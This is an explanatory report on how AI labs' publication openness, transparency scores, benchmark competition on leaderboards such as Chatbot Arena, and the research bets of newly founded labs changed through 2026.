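These policies show what Google and OpenAI wanted to keep private, but not how much companies publish overall. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count, covering all 56,800 main-track papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The team used a language model to record whether any of a paper's authors worked in industry and whether the paper gave the details others would need to repeat the work. They checked 160 random papers by hand and found that the model had classified the authors correctly in 96% of them.

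The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since. This doesn't prove that companies publish less, because the conferences grew from 6,616 accepted papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. If companies had published the same number of papers in both years, their share would still have fallen by 45%.

The papers became more open. The share of experimental papers that shared code and used open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Since 2018, industry papers have tended to give more of the details that Coakley's team looked for than purely academic papers have, although academics were still more likely to share code at most of the conferences in 2024. The improvement began before the first conference checklist in 2019, so the checklists don't seem to explain it.

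Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now submit mainly work that resembles academic research and no longer gives them a competitive advantage. This would explain how documentation could improve while companies became more secretive. The study covers only papers that companies submitted, so a lab that withheld its best work and carefully documented the rest would look more open than before.

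Company funding followed a similar curve. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten conferences to identify who funded the work. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. This method misses papers whose authors don't thank their own employer, and the sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the main conferences for the leading labs.

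Gnewuch and Ruas think companies were moving from conferences to preprints and their own websites, which are quicker and cheaper. Meta's first Llama paper, for example, appeared as a preprint that anyone could read. A company that skips a conference avoids peer review, but it isn't necessarily hiding anything.

Joint work between companies and universities also peaked around 2020 or 2021, according to *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024), which studied 20,549 papers from two conferences. Microsoft and Alibaba took part in most of the joint papers and Google in only 57, so the result is weak evidence of how OpenAI's closest rivals behaved.

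ChatGPT can't have started the decline, which began before its release in all three datasets. GPT-3 came out at about the time the decline began, but academic submissions also surged then, which would have reduced the companies' share even if no lab had changed its policy.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more directly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company up to 100 points for what it discloses about its main model, including the training data, the risks and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

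Much of that fall may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. The companies changed too, and only seven prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers had to search for public information on the rest, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. The earlier rise is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since 2024 was the first year companies could submit reports.

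Some companies clearly did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta also did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. The new questions alone probably don't explain drops that large, because Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, and OpenAI lost 14.

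The scores don't depend much on whether a lab is new. The newcomer xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14, and IBM had the highest, 95. But AI21 Labs and Writer, both much younger than Google, came just below IBM. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments presumably ask more questions than people who use a chatbot at home.

The leading labs are especially secretive about how they make their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, compute and other inputs. Labs that release their models' weights can still be secretive about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points overall, though all three had released the weights of the models the index assessed.

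### Competition, profit or safety?

Safety is the most convincing explanation for why OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of GPT-2. Its founders had discussed withholding dangerous work since 2015, and it wasn't selling the model. OpenAI also released the largest version after nine months, which it would have had little reason to do if it were protecting a commercial secret. The announcement brought OpenAI a lot of publicity, but that doesn't show the concern was insincere.

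Safety explains the later restrictions less well than competition does. Sutskever ranked it below competition as a reason for withholding details about GPT-4. A lab mainly worried about misuse would withhold dangerous methods and publish its safety findings promptly, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety information late. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish results that make Gemini look bad has no safety justification.

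Competition and profit are harder to separate, because a secret is worth money only if a rival could use it. Google had less reason to keep the transformer secret in 2017, when nobody was using the design to threaten its search business. By 2023, OpenAI was. ChatGPT very likely led Google to restrict its papers when it did, given Dean's reported explanation and the three-month gap.

Google would probably have become more secretive eventually even without OpenAI. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, when it published the method in 2021. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 without the code. After scientists protested, it released the code six months later, but only for non-commercial use. Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, was by then using the system to develop medicines. OpenAI had no comparable product, so the prospect of profits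 from drugs explains the secrecy better than competition from ChatGPT does. Research on language models would presumably also have become more secretive once they started to make money, whichever lab first made them popular.

A lab's position in the market seems to affect its openness more than its age does. Mistral became known in 2023 for releasing open weights, but by 2025 it offered its main model, Medium 3, only as a service. Meta, too, was most open while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI became more open with gpt-oss, under pressure from Chinese open models. New labs are open largely because they are usually behind. If so, a steady supply of new labs would keep some advanced research public, even if most of them later became as secretive as the labs they had challenged.

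DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it has stayed open despite its success. It may have less need for secrecy because a hedge fund backs it, but openness also helps labs recruit. Most researchers want other scientists to see their work, and the Financial Times reported that DeepMind's new rules had contributed to some departures. Apple had the same problem in 2016, when high salaries didn't make up for a ban on publishing.

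## How do new labs change competition on benchmarks?

New labs depend on benchmarks more than established labs do, because a good score is the easiest way for an unknown developer to get noticed. Established labs then compete on the same tests, and every lab has a reason to make its scores look as good as possible. New labs have added competitors, but the best-documented case of a flattering score involves Meta, which had been doing AI research for over a decade.

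### Why an unknown lab needs a score

Customers, investors and researchers considering a job at a new lab can't learn much about its model from the lab's own description. A benchmark score lets them compare the model with others. Testing costs very little compared with training, and a lab with a poor model can't easily get a good score if somebody else runs the test.

Mistral had little to show at first except Mistral 7B's benchmark scores. DeepSeek reported R1's results on the AIME, as OpenAI had done for o1. A newcomer has good reason to choose a test that an incumbent has already used, because readers know what a good score looks like.

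Incumbents that ignore a new lab and rely on their reputation risk losing customers, many of whom can switch models with little effort. If a lab leaves a popular test out of its announcement, people may also assume it did badly. Labs competed on benchmarks before OpenAI existed; AlexNet, for example, became well known by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

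Suppose a lab has ten versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,200 on some leaderboard, and measured ratings vary by chance with a standard error of 10 points. If the lab submits one version, its rating will be 1,200 on average. If it tests all ten in private and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 1,215 on average, although the model is no better.

The expected gain is the standard error multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of versions:

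| Versions tested | Factor | Gain with a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

A rival with a better model, whose true rating is 1,210, would rank below the lucky version about two times in three if it submitted only once. Four times as many votes would halve the standard error and therefore the gain. New votes after the release also pull the lucky version's rating back towards 1,200.

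In practice the versions usually differ, and when they do, part of the gain is real. Whether users benefit depends on how closely the test matches what they want.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard created in 2023, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates skill from the results of paired contests. On the Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

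P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A 50-point lead therefore means winning about 57% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the ones they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. The startup Reka had one, and the team found none from academic labs.

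Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, without telling the organisers, to see how much luck matters. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. They were, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

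LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated by simulation that testing 20 versions would add about 50 points to a lab's best score. LMArena objected that this estimate rested on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and put the gain at about 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes. By the factors in the table, the simulation implies a standard error of about 27 points, and LMArena's figure implies about 5. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. With that much error, keeping the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 20 points. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of contests, but it is enough to pass several rivals in a crowded ranking.

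The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said any developer could submit as many versions as its system could handle, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledged. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena now marks the released model's rating as provisional until the model collects 2,000 new votes.

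Established labs may gain more from Arena data than from lucky scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks, which shows how a lab can get much better at one test without making a much better model. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard might differ.

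The best-known example is Meta's Llama 4, whose Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025. The ranking puzzled users who thought Maverick was worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Luck can't explain such a large drop, so voters evidently preferred the version Meta entered to the one it released.

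### How close the leading labs are

The overall index from Artificial Analysis combines nine tests. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported these results for the four highest-scoring labs it named:

| Lab | Best model | Index score | Individual tests led by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 1 |
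| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 1 |

Meta led the ninth test, a set of questions about long professional documents. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level overall and held the top five places, but five labs could truthfully advertise a first place. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top a separate index run by Epoch AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes the performance of frontier models as converging. The 2025 edition reported a 5.4% gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, down from 11.9% a year earlier. These percentages are hard to interpret because the Arena's scale has no natural zero.

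The gaps also depend heavily on the tests, so a lab can appear to catch up or fall behind because the tests changed. Two weeks before the October results, GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. It was only one point behind on the new version of the index, which added two tests and revised three. The same revision increased the gap between the best American model and Moonshot's from three points to 12.

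Anthropic held first place on the index in early September, mid-October and late October, though with different models. Below the top two, the order changed quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among labs and Google seventh. By late October, Google had risen to third because of its new Gemini 4 model and perhaps the new tests.

The lead on Chatbot Arena could change within days. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that no lab could develop a new model that fast, so Google was probably testing several versions at once. Some changes of leader therefore result from how labs use the leaderboard and are weak evidence of the pace of research.

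### Meta's return and OpenAI's code red

After Llama 4's poor reception, Meta reorganised its AI work in mid-2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired heavily from its rivals. The division then behaved much like a new lab trying to establish itself. It released four Muse Spark models in five months, and the latest ranked third on the Intelligence Index on 2 September 2026, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The highest-scoring variant was available only to Meta's partners at the time.

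That took Meta about 14 months from the reorganisation, slightly less than DeepSeek took from its founding to R1. Meta already had chips, money and many researchers, so this is a poor guide to how fast a real newcomer could move. But it suggests that an incumbent that has fallen behind can catch up about as quickly as a well-funded new lab can.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the old version of the index, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the new version, Meta was not among the top six.

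Meta has also begun to compete on price. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task. Muse Wonder scores eight points more than Ember but costs about 50 times as much. When several labs have similar scores, a lab can stand out by offering the same score at a lower price, which customers probably value more than a top score one point higher.

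OpenAI, an incumbent, declared a "code red" in response to a rival's results. On 1 December 2025, less than two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He asked for a "surge" of work and told them to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

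Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on some benchmarks. *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Google's chatbot had also gained those users in just three months. Altman wanted improvements mainly in speed, reliability and personalisation, which most benchmarks don't measure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Gemini's scores probably contributed to the code red, but OpenAI seems to have been more concerned about losing users.

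OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. The model must have been nearly finished already, so the code red can at most have sped up its release. The delay to agents may have mattered more, since agents became one of the main areas of competition in 2026.

### Do benchmarks help or distort research?

Shared tests help buyers most when a lab is new. Without them, people would have had only DeepSeek's word that R1 was as good as o1. Shared tests also expose weak claims. The leaderboard that made Llama 4 look better than it was also showed how much worse the released version was. Government testers found that Kimi K3 lagged far behind American models in cyberattack ability despite its strong general scores.

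The drawback is that labs focus on work that raises their benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that recent progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, which labs have explicitly targeted. But labs have other reasons to favour these subjects. Answers are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, and companies pay a lot for good coding models. Benchmarks probably strengthened this preference more than they created it.

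High scores also leave out much of what an employer would want. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

Evaluators now hide more of their questions so that labs can't train on them. Private or held-out tests made up 20% of the Artificial Analysis index before September 2026, 40% after that month's revision and 60% by the end of October. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors or bias, and hiding them doesn't stop a lab from learning what tends to score well on a test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its users keep asking new questions.

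### Why tests are getting longer

A test stops being useful when the best models all score close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason in September 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 retired tests and nine in the index. The retired tests include the 2025 edition of AIME, the contest on which o1 and R1 had become known for their 2024 scores.

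METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no built-in maximum, for which it records how long skilled people take to complete each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a horizon of five hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert five hours, however long the model takes.

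The measure still needs tasks that are hard enough, and most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours on the measure in early 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), which is too wide to be of much use for comparing labs.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons on the original tasks had doubled about every four months, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially in the update. METR also tested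 models on work that requires more judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

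Long test tasks can also be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolation may explain part of this gap, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

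Longer tests may make it harder for new labs to get noticed. Having two experts complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work before anyone tested a model. Few organisations can afford that, and METR concentrates on frontier models. A new lab could run the AIME on its own model in an afternoon, but to get a time horizon from METR, it first has to persuade METR that the model is worth testing.

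## Do the labs founded since 2024 pursue different research?

Many of the labs founded since 2024 set out to study problems they think the largest labs neglect, such as learning from much less data. But established labs are working on nearly all the same ideas, and few of the new labs have published enough for outsiders to judge how different their research is. Most are less than two years old, so they probably haven't changed the field much yet, except by hiring people.

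### Money before results

Mistral and DeepSeek drew attention with their benchmark scores. Most of the newer labs raised money on the strength of their founders' careers, before they had a model to test. People in the industry call them neolabs, meaning startups that do research first and work out what to sell later. The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 of them that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to Founder Park's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). That averages almost $800 million each, though most had no revenue.

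Leonis compares how investors value these companies to an auction of researchers who have left big employers, with each famous founder or recruit raising the price. Biotechnology companies also spend investors' money for years before selling anything, but each stage of a clinical trial gives their investors a result to judge. A neolab may raise a second round at a higher valuation with little to show for the first. Investors accept this partly because a breakthrough in AI could bring in paying customers within months.

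In the first eight months of 2026, at least nine AI companies passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding, according to 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026). Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, registered a company in May. By August it was valued at about $2 billion but had no product.

The table compares seven of the best-known new labs. AMI Labs is the company of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

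| Lab | Founded | Founders came from | Stated research bet | Money raised | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | Models that generalise better and are safe by design | $7 billion | Nothing public in its first two years |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Google DeepMind | Reinforcement learning for coding, later open-weight frontier models | At least $2 billion | Asimov, a tool that answers questions about a company's code |
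| Thinking Machines Lab | Early 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | AI that people can customise and work with | At least $2 billion | Technical articles and Tinker, a service for retraining open-weight models |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Meta | Models of the physical world | About $1 billion | No product; only research in its first year |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | Mainly Stanford University | Training with far less data and compute | About $1.2 billion | No product |
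| Ineffable Intelligence | Early 2026 | Google DeepMind | Learning from experience instead of human examples | $1.1 billion | No major public result |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Google | Automating research | $1.2 billion | Early results shown privately to a few companies |

Together, these seven labs have raised at least $15 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure in less than five months. A new lab has far less compute than Anthropic, so it has a practical reason to try a different approach from Anthropic's.

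### Learning from less data

Language models need far more text than people do. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, around 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also learn by seeing and touching things, but it suggests that much better learning methods are possible. Such methods would be valuable because, under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law for data, halving a model's loss takes about 1,500 times as much text.

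Flapping Airplanes is looking for such methods. Its co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The lab is also writing its own software to run Nvidia's chips, because Spector thinks even 10% more performance from each chip would be worth a lot. This part of its work is much more ordinary, since DeepSeek did something similar for V3 and all the large labs employ engineers to do it.

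Established labs also want to save data and compute, and DeepMind's 2022 correction to OpenAI's scaling rule saved a lot of compute. Flapping Airplanes differs from them because it hopes for a far larger saving and has no products to maintain while it looks for one.

Sutskever has made a related argument for SSI. In November 2025 he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). He expected more data, parameters and compute to keep improving models, but not to produce another leap like the last one. He sees it as a basic weakness of current models that they are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations.

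Eight months later SSI was preparing to scale up too. It announced that an investment from Nvidia would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year, and said its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI could still be pursuing different research, since a lab with a better learning method would also want to run it on as many chips as possible. But without a better method, SSI would be competing against larger labs that started scaling earlier.

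SSI may be working on models that keep learning after their training ends. Existing models can use a new document during a conversation but lose it afterwards, because reading it doesn't change their weights. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described unconfirmed accounts that SSI had found a way to update the weights as a model reads. Earlier attempts to do this sometimes erased the model's existing knowledge or safety training. An SSI investor said the first model would come out around the end of August, but SSI doesn't seem to have released it by early December.

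Other startups are working on the same problem. Noeri, which two Stanford professors founded in 2026, also promises AI that improves with use. It does this mostly by adjusting the instructions and tools around existing models, and a person approves each change, according to *Stanford professors’ AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia* (Dina, 2026).

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Investors valued the company at $5.1 billion, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In a 2025 essay, Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that imitating human writing can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They expected future systems to learn mainly from their own experience.

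Silver had already done this with games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Games suit this method unusually well because the rules determine who has won, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and the program always has an opponent of its own strength.

Running a laboratory or a company has none of these advantages. An untrained agent would rarely earn a reward, which is the problem that caused OpenAI's Universe to fail. DeepSeek avoided this problem with R1 by starting from a pretrained model. Ineffable will have to find another solution or use more human data than Silver's essay suggests.

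All the leading labs now use reinforcement learning heavily, but they apply it to models that have already learned from human text. Ineffable's approach is therefore a real departure, if the lab keeps to it. It is also risky, since pretraining gives rivals a large head start on almost any useful task.

Reflection AI's research plans have become more like those of the incumbents. Former DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded the company in 2024, and it first used reinforcement learning to build coding agents. In October 2025, when it raised $2 billion, Reflection said it would train open-weight frontier models as an American alternative to DeepSeek's. Many researchers would welcome those weights, but DeepSeek had already taken the same approach.

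### Models of the physical world

Language models predict text, but LeCun wants a world model that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as he put it in a podcast quoted by O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*. Such a model learns a function f from recordings of what happens in the world:

next state = f(current state, action)

A robot could use f to predict the likely results of several movements, then make the movement that would bring it closest to its goal. It would not have to try each movement for real, which is slow and sometimes breaks things.

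LeCun's preferred design predicts a compressed description of the next state rather than every pixel of the next image. Much of an image, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and irrelevant to what a robot should do.

LeCun had already developed this idea at Meta. In June 2025, before he left, the company published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Google DeepMind also has world models, including Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move through.

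Incumbents were already funding research on world models. LeCun left Meta after clashing with its leaders over research direction, and Meta planned to work with his new company, AMI Labs, as Axios reported. World models were one project among many at Meta, but AMI Labs can make them its main purpose. That focus could matter a great deal if world models need several years of steady funding before they beat language models at anything customers want.

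Some researchers are turning to world models because they find language models less interesting than before. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he left his doctorate at Brown University to start the company Overworld. He told O'Brien that the field had passed the point of doing fundamental research on language models. That seems too pessimistic, since o1 and R1 changed how labs train them during those years, but his view explains why people leave a subject that still attracts most of the money.

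The term "world model" is also used loosely. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, emphasizes models that learn how light falls on a surface or how a garden looks from a new angle. Such a model might be excellent for making games and films but less useful for controlling a robot.

### Automating AI research

Discovery Loop wants AI agents to do much of the work of improving AI, and later much of the work in other sciences and engineering. In a typical loop, an agent proposes a change to a model or its software, runs an experiment, measures the result and keeps the change if it helps. The next agent starts from the improved version.

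The lab had run more than 5,000 such loops by December, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). Jeff Dean, its chief executive, also wrote that productivity per person among its 43 people was at least ten times what they had seen elsewhere. He didn't say how they had measured this or how much their models had improved. Outsiders can learn little from the number of loops, because one loop could produce anything from a new training method to a 0.1% speedup in a program.

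Automating AI research is the least unusual of the main bets. In 2016, Quoc Le, another of Discovery Loop's founders, and Barret Zoph published a method at Google in which one neural network designed others by trial and reward. In 2025, DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to rewrite programs and tests the results. AlphaEvolve found a change that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI said the same year that it aimed to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

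Incumbents have an advantage here because they can use their best unreleased models as the researchers. Discovery Loop's advantage is that Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who designed much of Google's computing infrastructure, could build its software for automated experiments from scratch. Alphabet, which owns Google, invested in the company, so it will profit if its former employees turn out to be right.

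Startups have more room in fields where the incumbents lack data. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science unit until April 2026, has since launched Warp Sciences to automate the chemistry of improving promising drug molecules. Its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves to record their experiments, and Warp will train its own models on those recordings, according to *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Weil thinks frontier models have changed chemistry less than software or mathematics because they haven't been trained on enough experimental data. Larger labs couldn't just download such data, though they could collect it too.

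### Where DeepMind's researchers went

Discovery Loop's founders left Google in August 2026, on the day Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind. In June, Gemini co-leader Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper.

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, poor morale, frustration over Google's position in AI and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. A former engineer said people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and suddenly had to build products. DeepMind's stricter publication rules may also have put off some researchers.

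Nolan also published an analysis by the data company Zeki, which used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of these companies' hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. The number of people it hired fell by less, because other companies were hiring more. If hiring in that region grew at the worldwide rate of 23% a year, DeepMind's hiring there fell by about 30%.

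DeepMind is still growing worldwide, but it now hires only about two people for each one who leaves, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind that quarter, so the earlier figure may be too high if Zeki counted the Brain staff as arrivals. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. A company that is expanding quickly will have a high ratio even if its staff are no happier, and Anthropic's technical workforce has been growing by about 152% a year.

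Most people who leave DeepMind seem to move to another large lab that builds similar models, rather than to a startup. Of those who left in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%. The other 40% may have gone to startups, universities or other companies. Zeki also didn't count managers or executives, who are probably more likely than most to found a lab.

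Some of the people who remain at DeepMind work on projects other than Gemini. DeepMind has been gaining specialists in robotics and machine learning for science while losing specialists in language models. Language models, including those that also handle images or sound, made up 19.2% of leavers' specialities and 15.6% of joiners'. DeepMind is therefore hiring in some of the areas that new labs consider neglected. However, it has lost a lot of experience in machine learning for science, since 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left.

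### What has come of the new labs

Thinking Machines Lab has released more than most of the new labs. Its founder Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the lab had released anything. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, which lets researchers retrain open-weight models without managing the chips themselves. It has also published detailed articles on fine-tuning with less compute and on getting a model to give the same answer every time. This work may help other researchers much as OpenAI's Gym did, but it improves the current kind of language model rather than offering an alternative.

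Several founders have already gone back to large labs. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025, and his co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI three months later. Daniel Gross, who co-founded SSI with Sutskever and Daniel Levy, left for Meta in mid-2025, after Sutskever had reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Shazeer left Google to co-found Character.AI, returned in August 2024 under a deal between the two companies, and left again for OpenAI 22 months later.

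These moves weaken the case that new labs add variety. Founders who return may bring new ideas, but Zoph and Metz had spent less than two years away from OpenAI, too little time to develop a very different research programme. Larger companies can also benefit without buying a lab or rehiring its founders. Alphabet has invested in SSI and Discovery Loop, and its venture arm GV has invested in Flapping Airplanes. Nvidia has invested in SSI and Flapping Airplanes, which both hope to use its chips better.

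### Exploration or duplication?

Supporters of the new labs think founders can explore ideas large companies neglect. A team at Google or OpenAI has to compete for chips with a product that earns billions of dollars, and managers can reassign the team when a rival pulls ahead. During 2025 and 2026, DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold 2 authors to other projects, including Gemini. A startup with a billion dollars and no customers can protect its researchers from these pressures for a few years.

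Sceptics reply that the startups divide up scarce researchers and pursue the same goals with too little compute. Axios noted in November 2025 that the cost of training favours companies such as Google and Meta, which might eventually buy the startups to get the ideas back. The nine fast-growing companies that 虎嗅网 examined all fell into three groups: customisable AI, AI for the physical world, and new foundations for AI such as world models and self-improvement. Investors may encourage this overlap, since it is easier to raise money for an idea that other investors are already funding.

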